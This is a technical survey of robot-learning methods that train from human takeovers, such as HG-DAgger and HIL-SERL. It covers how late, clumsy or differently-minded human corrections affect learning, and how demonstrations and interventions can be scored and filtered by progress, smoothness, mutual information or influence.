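# Robot learning methods that tolerate noisy or suboptimal human interventions

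## How robots learn from human takeovers, and the assumption that the human is right

In learning from interventions, a person watches a robot attempt a task, takes control when the attempt goes wrong, and gives control back once the problem has passed. A learning algorithm then improves the rule the robot uses to choose its movements, based on the recording. The method grew out of imitation learning, where a robot copies recorded demonstrations, and is now also used in reinforcement learning, where a robot improves by trial and error, guided by a reward.

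Most methods that learn from human takeovers assume that the person takes control at the right moment and then does something worth learning. Real operators are often late or clumsy, or have a different way of doing the task in mind. How much harm this does depends on how the algorithm uses the data. Of the two standard baselines, HG-DAgger copies the person's actions, while HIL-SERL feeds them to a reinforcement learner. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still used both as baselines when it tested a new method on a real arm, with 20 initial demonstrations and corrections from a 3D mouse.

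### A peg, a hole and a late takeover

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-jointed arm to fit a peg into a matching hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, using camera images. An operator supervised with a 3D mouse, a desktop knob that moves the robot's hand when she pushes or twists it. In the example attempt below, the robot makes 10 decisions a second and at most 100 in total, the settings that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used for pushing a memory card into its slot in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (the HIL-SERL paper). The other details are invented.

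The robot carries the peg toward the hole. At step 30 it starts to drift right. At step 40 the peg lands on the rim, 4 mm off target, and the robot keeps pressing down. The operator waits a second to see whether the peg will slip in by itself, then takes over at step 50. She lifts the peg and pushes it too far left, so that after step 57 it hangs 3 mm beyond the hole. She brings it back and lets go of the mouse after step 64. The robot lowers the peg, which seats at step 75.

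The *takeover* happens at step 50. The *corrections* are the 15 actions that the operator, or *corrector*, takes from step 50 to step 64. Her *gating* is how she usually decides when to step in, which here means waiting until the robot is plainly stuck. The *pre-takeover segment* is the robot's own steps just before the takeover, in this attempt steps 30 to 49, and it presumably contains the mistake.

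### Policies, rewards and values

The robot follows a *policy*, written $\pi$, which maps a *state* $s$ to an *action* $a$. The state is what the robot observes at one step (camera images, the position and speed of its hand, contact forces), and the action here is a small commanded motion of the hand. Most policies in this field are probabilistic, so $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

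Reinforcement learning also needs a reward. On real robots this is usually a *sparse reward*, which arrives only when the task succeeds: 1 when the peg seats, 0 at every other step. In HIL-SERL, a classifier trained on images of success and failure makes that judgement. A *discount* $\gamma$ slightly below 1 shrinks the reward for every step of delay, and the learner tries to maximise the expected sum

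$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

Luo and colleagues set the discount factor for the memory card task to $\gamma = 0.97$, so the reward at step 75 is worth $0.97^{25} \approx 0.47$ at the moment of the takeover. If the operator had stopped over the hole instead of passing it, she could have handed back control eight steps sooner, and the same reward would have been worth $0.97^{17} \approx 0.60$. A reward for success alone therefore still penalises a clumsy correction, because it takes longer.

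The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a;\ \pi\Big].$$

A neural network, the *critic*, estimates it from past experience. A *replay buffer* stores this experience as transitions (state, action, reward, next state), from which the learner draws random batches. The buffer lets the learner use actions that its own policy did not choose, including a human's corrections.

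### Why copying needs a corrector at all

The simplest way to learn from a person involves no reward. *Behaviour cloning* collects demonstrations $D$ and fits the policy to them as an ordinary prediction problem, minimising

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a|s).$$

For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, this is equivalent to least-squares regression, so the robot learns the average action people took in each state.

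The robot's own actions determine what it sees next, so a small error carries it to a state slightly off the demonstrated path, where the demonstrations offer less guidance and it errs again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, its extra cost over an attempt of $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100, which is the largest cost possible when each step costs at most 1, so it guarantees nothing for a policy that is 99% accurate on the expert's states.

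*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews work showing that, for discrete actions, changing the loss function can be enough to stop errors from growing with the length of the task. Robot arms have continuous actions, however, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then compound exponentially even when the physical system is stable. The same paper finds that expert data with good coverage avoids this compounding, which supports asking a human what to do in the states the robot actually reaches.

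Ross and colleagues proposed a method for collecting such data, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current policy runs, an expert labels every state it visits with the action she would have taken, and the policy is retrained on these labels and all earlier data. The extra cost now grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the robot's *own* states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the extra cost in the example above drops from 100 to 1.

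That bound already assumes, in two ways, that the human corrector is competent. First, it limits only how much worse the robot does than the expert, so if the expert is mediocre, it guarantees only mediocre performance. Second, $u$ stays small only if the expert can recover quickly from the robot's mistakes. In the worst case, $u$ grows with $T$ and the advantage over plain behaviour cloning disappears.

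### HG-DAgger: copy whatever the human does

DAgger asks people for something they do badly. They must name the right action at each moment while the robot, or a random mixture of robot and human, does the moving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that a person deprived of feedback from the machine perceives a lag in the controls and gives worse labels. Their remedy is to let the human do the gating. HG-DAgger stands for human-gated DAgger, and it runs like this:

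1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run until the human judges that it has left the set of safe states.
3. The human takes control, steers the system back to safety, and returns control when she chooses. The algorithm records her states and actions during this stretch only.
4. After a batch of attempts, add the recordings to the dataset, train the policy again on everything, and go back to step 2.

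Formally, with $g(x) = 1$ when the human judges state $x$ unsafe and 0 otherwise, the system follows

$$\pi_i(x) = g(x)\,\pi_H(x) + (1-g(x))\,\pi_{N_i}(o),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_{N_i}$ is the current policy and $o$ is the robot's partial view of $x$.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between stationary obstacles. Each method began with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels, and then had five more rounds of about 2,000 labels. On a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. They warn that this was too little driving to support firm conclusions. It also matters that the expert was driving with a steering wheel and pedals, a far more practised skill than nudging a peg with a 3D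 mouse.

HG-DAgger relies on the human to give good corrections and to take over in time. Kelly and colleagues expect high-quality labels because the human has uninterrupted control, and they say in a footnote that the method does not suit domains where the human cannot quickly spot and react to danger. Both conditions fail in the peg example. All 15 corrections enter the dataset with equal weight, including the ones that carried the peg past the hole, so the policy learns to keep moving left when the peg is directly above the hole. The dataset has no record of the drift that began at step 30, because the human was not in control then, so the robot learns how to get off the rim but not how to avoid landing on it.

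Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, point out that HG-DAgger discards every step the human did not correct, including good ones. The obvious fix is to keep those steps and give corrections extra weight, but they note that this assumes the teacher can always correct bad behaviour.

### HIL-SERL: use the corrections without copying them

HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning) trains a reinforcement learner on the same kind of data. It keeps two replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the RL buffer stores data collected during training. Human corrections go into both buffers, while the policy's own transitions go only into the RL buffer. Each training batch takes half its transitions from each buffer.

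From each batch the learner updates two networks. The critic moves toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - (r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\bar Q(s',a')])\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the target steady. The policy then moves toward actions that the critic rates highly, with a small bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. The human's action appears in the critic's loss as one more thing that somebody tried. The policy's loss does not contain it, and no term rewards resemblance to the human. If the overshoot leads to a later success than a direct push, the critic can in principle learn as much, and the policy can do better than its teacher.

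On the memory-card task, Luo and colleagues report that their reinforcement learner succeeded in all 100 test attempts, against 29% for HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and interventions. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the reinforcement learner succeeded in 48% of attempts on that task and 0% on a two-armed dashboard assembly, where it reached 100% with corrections. Takeovers therefore matter a great deal even to a learner that does not copy them. However, the comparison with HG-DAgger does not isolate the effect of correction quality, because Luo and colleagues did not vary it.

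The human's influence comes in through the sampling. If the demonstration buffer holds $N_D$ transitions and the RL buffer $N_R$, a correction is more likely to enter a batch than one of the policy's own steps by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{N_R}{N_D}.$$

The memory-card run used 32,000 RL transitions. Suppose the demonstration buffer had grown to 4,000 by then: the factor is 9. For the peg, the attempt divides up like this:

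| Steps | What happens | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | robot approaches | ignores | RL buffer |
| 30–49 | robot drifts, then jams | ignores | RL buffer |
| 50–57 | operator lifts, pushes left, overshoots | copies | both buffers |
| 58–64 | operator comes back to the hole | copies | both buffers |
| 65–75 | robot lowers and seats the peg | ignores | RL buffer |

Oversampling corrections assumes that they are informative. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider it a key reason why such systems work. When the reward is sparse, successes are rare early on, and most of them lie along paths that a human supplied. Oversampling helps if the corrections lead to success. If they wander or end in another jam, half of each batch comes from a buffer that is filling up with detours that earn no reward, while the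 drift at step 30 is sampled only at the ordinary rate.

Too much help can also harm learning. Luo and colleagues advise against persistently giving long corrections that finish the task, because these inflate the critic's estimates, particularly early in training, and can make learning unstable. They do not explain why this happens, but the critic probably cannot yet tell the operator's actions from the robot's in similar states, so it credits the robot with successes that only the operator could have achieved. They themselves gave long corrections while the policy was immature and shorter ones as it improved.

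Zhao and colleagues say that earlier real-robot methods, including HIL-SERL, often assume that human interventions are optimal in every state. This claim seems too strong for HIL-SERL, and they grant that its objective is compatible with suboptimal corrections. Their more convincing criticism is that HIL-SERL does not distinguish between states where the human is reliable and states where she is not.

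### Three ways for the corrector to be wrong

"Suboptimal" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

*Poor actions*, such as overshooting, are the clearest case. The human steps in for good reason but moves badly because the interface is awkward or the task needs more precision than she can manage. The handover can make this worse. *ROVE* (2026) cites work on robotic hands in which a mismatch at takeover made the hand jump abruptly and worsened the robot's later performance, and it treats corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality from the outset. HG-DAgger learns to reproduce the bad motion. HIL-SERL is less affected, provided that its critic is trained on enough alternatives to rank the motion low.

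*Poor timing* can occur however well the corrector moves. If the operator had slid the peg perfectly into line at step 50, she would still have been two seconds late. The RLIF paper (Luo and colleagues) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies her learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation. People intervene late partly because of what they can see. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that takeovers tend to follow a stall in progress rather than a single bad action. Many newer policies also commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, so the robot may have carried out part of a bad motion before the operator can tell that it is bad (*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, 2026). In HIL-SERL, late takeovers mostly mean that training gives less attention to the steps that caused the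 trouble, because those steps sit in the less favoured buffer.

The last fault arises when the operator's corrections, which may be sound, follow a different strategy from the robot's. Suppose the demonstrations taught the robot to touch down right of the hole on purpose and slide left until the peg drops in. Landing on the rim at step 40 is then part of the plan, but an operator who always lines the peg up in the air sees a jam, takes over and lifts. Either strategy works, but the dataset now holds two actions for the same state, pressing down and lifting up, and least squares averages them into an action that hardly moves the peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the same kind of split between left-side and right-side grasps of an object, and trace it to sparse rewards, which accept any route to success. A learner with a critic has no need to average, since both strategies earn the reward.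 However, it may still spend a long time training on examples of the operator's strategy, sampled at several times the normal rate, even though it was never going to use that strategy.

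## Measuring how good the corrections are

Knowing which of the three faults a corrector has helps in choosing a learning method. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied this in simulation, where they could train a strong policy for each task and judge every human action against it, and they developed their Q-OIL algorithm from the results. A trainer with only a real robot arm has no such policy and must rely on rougher signs, such as how long the corrector takes and how much their movements vary.

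### Eight people against a reference policy

Eight participants each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks from Robomimic, a public set of simulated manipulation problems. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them corrections. The robot learned with HIL-SERL in each run. The participant watched two camera views on a screen and took over with a 3D mouse when the robot seemed to be failing or making no progress.

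Teegavarapu and colleagues also trained a reference policy $\pi^*$ for each task using RLPD, the reinforcement learning algorithm that underlies HIL-SERL. This gave them a critic $Q^*(s,a)$ and a state value $V^*(s)$, the expected discounted reward of the reference policy from state $s$. Under a sparse reward, a policy that will succeed in $n$ steps has a value of about $\gamma^n$, so $\log_\gamma V^*(s)$ is roughly the number of steps left.

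Their suboptimality score compares two such step counts:

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = 1 + \frac{\log_\gamma\big(Q^*(s,a)/Q^*(s,a^*)\big)}{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a^*)} = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the reference policy's action, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal if the robot takes action $a$ now and then follows the reference policy. The best action scores 1, and an action that doubles the remaining time scores 2. The table applies the average scores to a hand 20 steps from the goal, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount the paper lists for its learners.

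| Whose action | Average score | Steps to the goal | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.00 | 20 | 0.82 |
| Human demonstration | 1.91 | 38 | 0.68 |
| Human correction | 3.16 | 63 | 0.53 |

Taken literally, an average correction adds 43 steps, which is hard to believe. A single small movement in the wrong direction should add about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, and taking 22 steps instead of 20 gives a score of only 1.1. An action that drops the object can add many more, but few corrections do that. The high average is probably partly due to the score being a ratio, so the same two wasted steps double it when the goal is two steps away. Errors in the critic also matter. At 20 steps from the goal, an error of 0.05 in the estimated value changes the step count by about six. The ordering (corrections worse than demonstrations, demonstrations worse than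 the reference) is therefore more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

Reusing the formula also requires checking the reward, because the logarithm gives a step count only if the reward is 1 for success and 0 at all other steps. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, use a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 at all other steps, so their values would need converting first.

### Did the takeover help?

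A correction is one action in a longer rescue, so a second score covers a whole takeover segment of $k$ steps:

$$\text{Progress}(s_t \to s_{t+k}) = \frac{1}{k}\log_\gamma\frac{V^*(s_t)}{V^*(s_{t+k})}.$$

This score is the number of steps the robot got closer to the goal, divided by the number of steps the human took. A score of 1 means the human matched the reference policy's pace, 0 means the robot's distance from the goal did not change, and a negative score means the robot ended up further from the goal than when the human took over.

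In the peg example, suppose the reference policy would need 18 steps to finish from the jam at step 50 and 8 steps from the position where the operator lets go. Her takeover lasts 15 steps and shortens the remaining task by 10, so it scores 10/15, or 0.67. If the reference policy would need 15 steps from the point where she has overshot, her first eight actions score 3/8, or 0.38, and her last seven score 7/7, or 1. A single score for the whole takeover averages the mistake with the recovery, so anyone who wants to keep only the recovery has to score the two parts separately.

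In the study, 83.0% of takeover segments scored below 1 and 30.1% scored below 0. A segment can score below 1 and still solve the problem, as the peg operator's would. Scores below 0 are more serious. Necessary retreats, such as lifting a jammed peg before trying again, don't explain them, because the reference policy would have to lift the peg too, so $V^*$ already counts the lift as progress.

The other 17% of segments did as well as the reference policy or better. Nobody can beat an optimal policy for long in a simulator, so these segments suggest that the reference policy is suboptimal, its value estimates are noisy, or both. Any such noise must also have pushed some decent takeovers below zero.

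Results on real hardware give some support to the low scores. *ROVE* reports that even highly skilled motion-capture operators begin a takeover of a humanoid robot with unstable or hesitant movements, in a phase it calls the adaptation stage. They pull the hand back, keep manipulating from a position that is about to fail, or spend time matching their own posture to the robot's. A policy that cloned all the corrections with HG-DAgger often hesitated and did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. A humanoid with dexterous hands is much harder to steer than a simple arm with a gripper, so the effect on such an arm should be smaller.

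### What sets off a takeover

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people intervened after the value of the robot's state had levelled off or dropped. Progress over the last few steps, measured as $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, differed between states where people intervened and states where they did not. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best action, $Q^*(s,a_\pi)/Q^*(s,a^*)$, was nearly the same in both.

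The peg example shows why the first measure fails. Pressing down on the rim for one more step has almost the same $Q^*$ value as the best action, because $Q^*$ is calculated as if the reference policy acts next and lifts the peg immediately. The actual robot keeps pressing, and only a measure that spans several steps can show that it is stuck.

Stalled progress is still a weak predictor of any particular takeover. The team fitted a rule to the data and later used it to simulate a corrector. On held-out data, the rule caught about three in five of the moments at which people intervened (recall 0.606), but fewer than one in five of its alarms were right (precision 0.175). A rule based on the quality of the current action had a precision of 0.114 and a recall of 0.449, and random guessing at the human rate scored 0.084 on both. "Stalled" may also be too mild a word, since the best-fitting threshold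 was a fall in value of 0.158 over nine steps, which is like going from 20 steps from the goal to about 41.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied the same question on a real arm in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. They had 120 people watch the arm place shapes into coloured holes and push it by hand when they disagreed with it, which produced 3,585 corrections. A model using seven features of the motion predicted these corrections better than one using only path efficiency. Removing distance to the goal from the features improved the predictions, except when the very latest corrections were included. Direction and efficiency of movement were more useful than distance to the goal.

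This need not contradict the study in simulation, because straight-line distance differs from $V^*$. A peg jammed 4 mm from its hole is very close to the goal but still many steps from reaching it. Distance to the goal is therefore a poor substitute for $V^*$ when a trainer has no reference policy. The same data also show how late people stepped in, measured by how much of the planned motion the robot had completed. Only 6.5% of first corrections came before the 70% mark. Some of that delay was reasonable, since a robot heading for the wrong hole may look fine until it is nearly there.

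### Better than the robot, and different from it

According to the reference critic, the human's action was better than the one it replaced in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

The comparison gives both actions the same ideal continuation, so it leaves out the main benefit of a takeover, which is that the human, rather than the struggling robot, also chooses the next ten actions. It therefore does not show that half the corrections were useless. Measuring the benefit of a takeover would require comparing how the attempt ends with and without the human. The figure is still relevant to behaviour cloning, which learns from each action separately.

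The study also found that, at the states where people had corrected the robot, the fully trained policy preferred other actions, whose $Q^*$ values were at least as high as those of the human's actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to the humans and the final policy using different strategies, since both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A discounted value falls with every extra step, so people who used the same strategy more slowly would produce the same gap, even with the same success rate. A learned critic is also least reliable for actions that were rare in its training data. If the reference policy always grasps an object from the left, its critic may undervalue a good grasp from the right. Letting the human finish the task her way and counting the steps would help distinguish a different strategy from a poor one.

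The conditions of the study also limit what it says about other operators, and they do not all push the same way:

- The participants were familiar with teleoperation, and the robot's starting pose and the goal stayed fixed. Novices facing a new layout each time would probably score worse.
- The mouse controlled four degrees of freedom, three for position and one for the gripper. Tasks that also require turning the wrist are harder to correct.
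- Participants saw the scene on a screen and had no contact forces to feel. Someone standing next to a real arm can judge depth better and might do better as a result.

Smoothness scores depend on the input device as well as the operator. *Learning from the Best* (2026), a paper on choosing demonstrations by their smoothness, compared three ways of moving a robot arm. Guiding it by hand gave the smoothest motion, followed by virtual-reality controllers and then the 3D mouse, whose roughness scores were up to four times as large. Policies trained on the three kinds of data ranked in the same order by success. When operators score badly, it therefore makes sense to try another device before concluding that the operators are at fault.

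### Measures that need no reference policy

The easiest measure on a real robot is the number of steps per successful episode. Zhao and colleagues used it to compare two operators on Push-T, a task where the arm pushes a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. The skilled operator also trained better policies, and the gap was larger for HG-DAgger than for a method that also uses reward. The ratio of the two step counts, 1.26, resembles the suboptimality score over a whole attempt, with the skilled operator as the reference.

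At the discount factor of 0.97 used in these experiments, the 26 extra steps more than halve the discounted value of a success at the start ($0.97^{26}\approx 0.45$). Training attempts on Push-T also stopped at 120 steps, so an operator working at the slower pace would often run out of time.

Episode length is measured only on successful episodes, so an operator who fails often but succeeds quickly looks good. It is also a single total that does not show where in the task an operator is slow. Zhao and colleagues had only one operator of each kind, so they could not show how well episode length predicts training results in general.

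The spread of human actions gives more detail. If people do nearly the same thing every time they reach a certain state, they probably know what to do there. To estimate the spread, Zhao and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the actions in 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, and computed its entropy along the way. For $d$ action dimensions with the same standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, the entropy is

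$$H(s) = \frac{d}{2}\ln\big(2\pi e\,\sigma(s)^2\big),$$

so with six dimensions, doubling the standard deviation adds $6\ln 2 \approx 4.2$. Entropy was low while people picked up the knot and high where the task needed precision. In practice, a behaviour-cloning network that outputs both a mean action and a standard deviation for each state gives the same information from camera images.

Low spread does not guarantee good corrections, since an operator may overshoot to the left every time. High spread can also be harmless. For example, if half the demonstrations land the peg on the rim and slide it while the other half line it up in the air, a single normal distribution fitted to all of them will have a high spread. Takeovers also happen where the robot has gone wrong, and demonstrations rarely include those states, so the estimate there is mostly extrapolation. Refitting the distribution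 after collecting some corrections reduces this problem.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) found much more regularity in corrections than this picture suggests. On three tasks with a seven-jointed arm, two or three directions of combined joint movement accounted for 96 to 98% of the squared size of the corrections, and these directions barely changed when the researchers left out any one episode. But each direction includes movement both ways along the same line, so in the peg example this measure would treat the mistaken push past the hole and the move back as equally regular.

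Smoothness can be measured from the logged motion alone. *COBALT* (2026), a system for collecting demonstrations through smartphones, records completion time, the total distance and rotation travelled by the hand, and jitter, which is based on changes in the hand's velocity. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) scores each episode by combining several signals, including how often the commands reach their limits, how jerky the joints are and how much the commands chatter, so that operators get feedback while they are still collecting data. Raw jerk is a poor measure for assembly tasks because, as *Learning from the Best* points out, every contact produces a jolt, so a peg that correctly touches its hole worsens the score. *Learning from the Best* instead divides the motion at the moments of contact and measures smoothness in between.

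None of these measures covers gating. The share of steps under human control is an imperfect measure of it because it depends on both the corrector's habits and the robot's ability. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience each trained a policy to hang a mug, in three rounds of 25 episodes. In the first round they controlled the robot for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the steps. Over all three rounds the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. The second operator may have been slower, more cautious or supervising a worse policy, and the share alone is not enough to determine which.

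Corrections can be tested more cleanly when the robot's failures are known in advance. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise an arm through 64 scripted placements. The script made the arm fail either three times in four or once in four. This let them count *missed* corrections, where the robot was going to fail and the person did not step in, and *unnecessary* ones, where the person stepped in but the robot would have succeeded.

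People missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures, or about 5 out of 48, and intervened unnecessarily in 2.0% of its successes. They missed only 2.8% of the good robot's failures but interrupted 9.8% of its successes. The researchers had expected the opposite and suggest that people give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt and hold a strong one to a higher standard. A trainer can run the same test by replaying recorded attempts with known outcomes and asking the operator to take over whenever she normally would. Since the errors changed with the robot's ability, the test is worth repeating once the policy starts to succeed on its own.

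## Filtering out bad segments before training

The simplest way to handle poor interventions is to delete them. The trainer scores every recording, drops the worst and runs behaviour cloning on the rest, without changing the learning algorithm. Researchers have built most such filters for complete demonstrations and have rarely tried them on interventions.

Deleting data also has a cost. *Learning from the Best* gives a rough formula for the error of a policy cloned from the best $k$ demonstrations, each $T$ steps long:

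$$\mathcal{E}(k) \approx \bar\sigma^2(k) + \frac{C\,d}{kT}.$$

The term $\bar\sigma^2(k)$ is the average variance of the human's action in a given state. No policy can remove this variance, but it shrinks as the trainer drops erratic recordings. The other term is the error from fitting a policy of complexity $d$ to limited data, where $C$ is a constant, and it grows with every deletion. The formula leaves out coverage, a limitation noted in the paper. If only the clumsy recordings show a jammed peg, deleting them lowers the variance but leaves the policy no example of how to respond to a jam.

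### Four ways to score a recording

*Progress.* Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, train a classifier on pairs of camera frames from the same recording. It learns to predict how much time passed between them, in five bins that run from under half a second to over five seconds, so nobody has to label anything. The filter then works as follows:

1. The classifier receives the first and last frame of a two-second segment and predicts how many seconds' worth of progress, $T_p$, separates them.
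2. The segment's score is $2 - T_p$. A segment that achieves only half a second's worth of progress scores 1.5.
3. Each step gets an equal share of the score of every segment that contains it, and a discounted sum carries earlier scores forward to later steps.
4. The final score is half the step's own score and half the average for the whole recording, since a clumsy operator tends to be clumsy throughout.
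5. Steps that score above a fixed threshold are left out of training.

A separate filter removes near-duplicates, meaning segments whose images and actions both closely match those of another segment.

*Smoothness.* *Learning from the Best* proposes two scores. Spectral arc length (SAL) takes the speed of the robot's hand over time and splits it into slow and fast oscillations with a Fourier transform. If $L_k$ is the log-amplitude at frequency $f_k$, the score is minus the length of the curve through these points:

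$$\text{SAL} = -\sum_{k}\sqrt{(f_k-f_{k-1})^2+(L_k-L_{k-1})^2}.$$

Tremor and hesitation add high-frequency content and lengthen the spectral curve, so a score closer to zero means smoother motion. Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) divides the motion at contacts, fits a curve with few control points to each piece, and measures the average distance between the motion and the fitted curve. Such curves cannot follow jitter, so jitter increases the distance.

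*Mutual information.* Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score how well states predict actions. Their method, DemInf, estimates

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A|S).$$

The entropy $H(A|S)$ is low when people act consistently in each state. $H(A)$ is high when actions vary across the dataset, so a robot that always does the same thing does not score well. Two networks first compress each state and each short action sequence into a few numbers. For each recorded pair, the method finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then counts the recorded states ($n_s$) and actions ($n_a$) within that distance. The pair scores $-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$, up to a constant, where $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. If fifty recordings share a state but only five of them also share the action, people did many different things there, and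 the score is low. A demonstration's score is the average over its steps.

Hejna and colleagues deliberately average the step scores. In good demonstrations of placing a nut on a peg, the scores were lowest during the grasp because the exact moment the gripper closes is hard to predict. Filtering single steps would have deleted the grasps and kept the easy movements through free space.

*Influence.* Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score each demonstration by its effect on the policy's success. They run the trained policy several times and record a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. For each action $a'$ that the policy took in a state $s'$, an influence function estimates how much likelier that action would become if a training step $(s,a)$ counted for more. It does so from the gradients and curvature of the training loss, without retraining. The score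 of demonstration $\xi$ adds these up over runs of $H$ steps:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

A demonstration that pushed the policy toward what it did in failed runs gets a negative score. Unlike the other three scores, this one depends on whether the resulting policy works, so it requires test runs. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a two-armed task.

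### How much filtering helps

The clearest real-robot result for filtering by smoothness comes from Push Block, a task that a seven-jointed arm learned from 200 demonstrations. *Learning from the Best* trained policies on filtered subsets, random subsets of the same size, and the full dataset, then tested each policy in 25 attempts.

| Demonstrations kept | Best by TED | Best by SAL | Random (mean of three subsets) |
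|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 72% | 64% |
| 100 | 88% | 84% | 59% |
| 50 | 84% | 84% | 52% |
| All 200 | 68% | 68% | 68% |

The policy trained on the best 100 demonstrations succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts, and the one trained on all 200 succeeded in 17. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are 70 to 96% and 48 to 83%. The 20-point difference has an interval of about −2 to 42 points, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the gain from filtering is plausible but unproven. All six filtered policies beat the policy trained on the full set, but this is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because all six use the same 25 attempts by one baseline policy. Detecting a true difference between 68% and 88% with 80% probability would take about 63 attempts per policy.

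The advantage over random deletion is firmer. The three random subsets of 100 succeeded in 44 of 75 attempts, which puts the gap at 29 points with an interval of about 12 to 46. Smoothness does pick out better demonstrations on this task. (These intervals cover only luck in the test attempts, and luck in training would widen them.)

On Pick and Place, training on the 40 smoothest of 80 demonstrations, as ranked by TED, gave 76% success, the same as training on all 80. A random 40 gave 55%. The paper suggests that filtering did not improve on the full dataset because it was small and already fairly clean. The choice of score also matters. On a simulated tool-hanging task, filtering by SAL raised success from 63% to 71%, while filtering by TED lowered it to 58%, and a trainer would not have known beforehand which to use.

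*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, May 2026) compares several filters with an "oracle" that deletes the demonstrations people had labelled as worst. The two simulated tasks were putting a can in its place (Can) and a square nut on a peg (Square). Each task had one Robomimic dataset from six operators of varying skill and one dataset, Layman2, from 15 novices. Every filter deleted half the data. The table shows average success over three training runs for policies that received object positions instead of images. The last column is for the paper's own score, the total spectral power of the hand's path.

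| Dataset and task | No filter | Oracle | DemInf | CUPID | Spectral power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Can | 91% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Robomimic Square | 87% | 85% | 89% | 77% | 90% |
| Layman2 Can | 31% | 71% | 78% | 21% | 86% |
| Layman2 Square | 44% | 73% | 66% | 27% | 79% |

Even the oracle did not help on Robomimic Square. With camera images, success was 90% with it and 87% without it, well within the variation between training runs. On the novices' data for the same task, it raised success from 44% to 73%. Because the task is the same, the difference must come from the data. Robomimic's weaker operators were probably still good enough that their demonstrations helped training more than they hurt it.

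Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on Robomimic Square, while about 15% of the data was enough for a simple lifting task. Hejna and colleagues found that a real robot putting a pen in a cup did slightly better when trained on all the data than on the half that DemInf scored highest, even though half the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. They suggest that, because the task was harder, the policy needed the extra images to learn what the scene looks like. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports that deleting demonstrations with unreliable instruction labels raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, but that the lost data can hurt stages that depend on fine control, such as placing an object.

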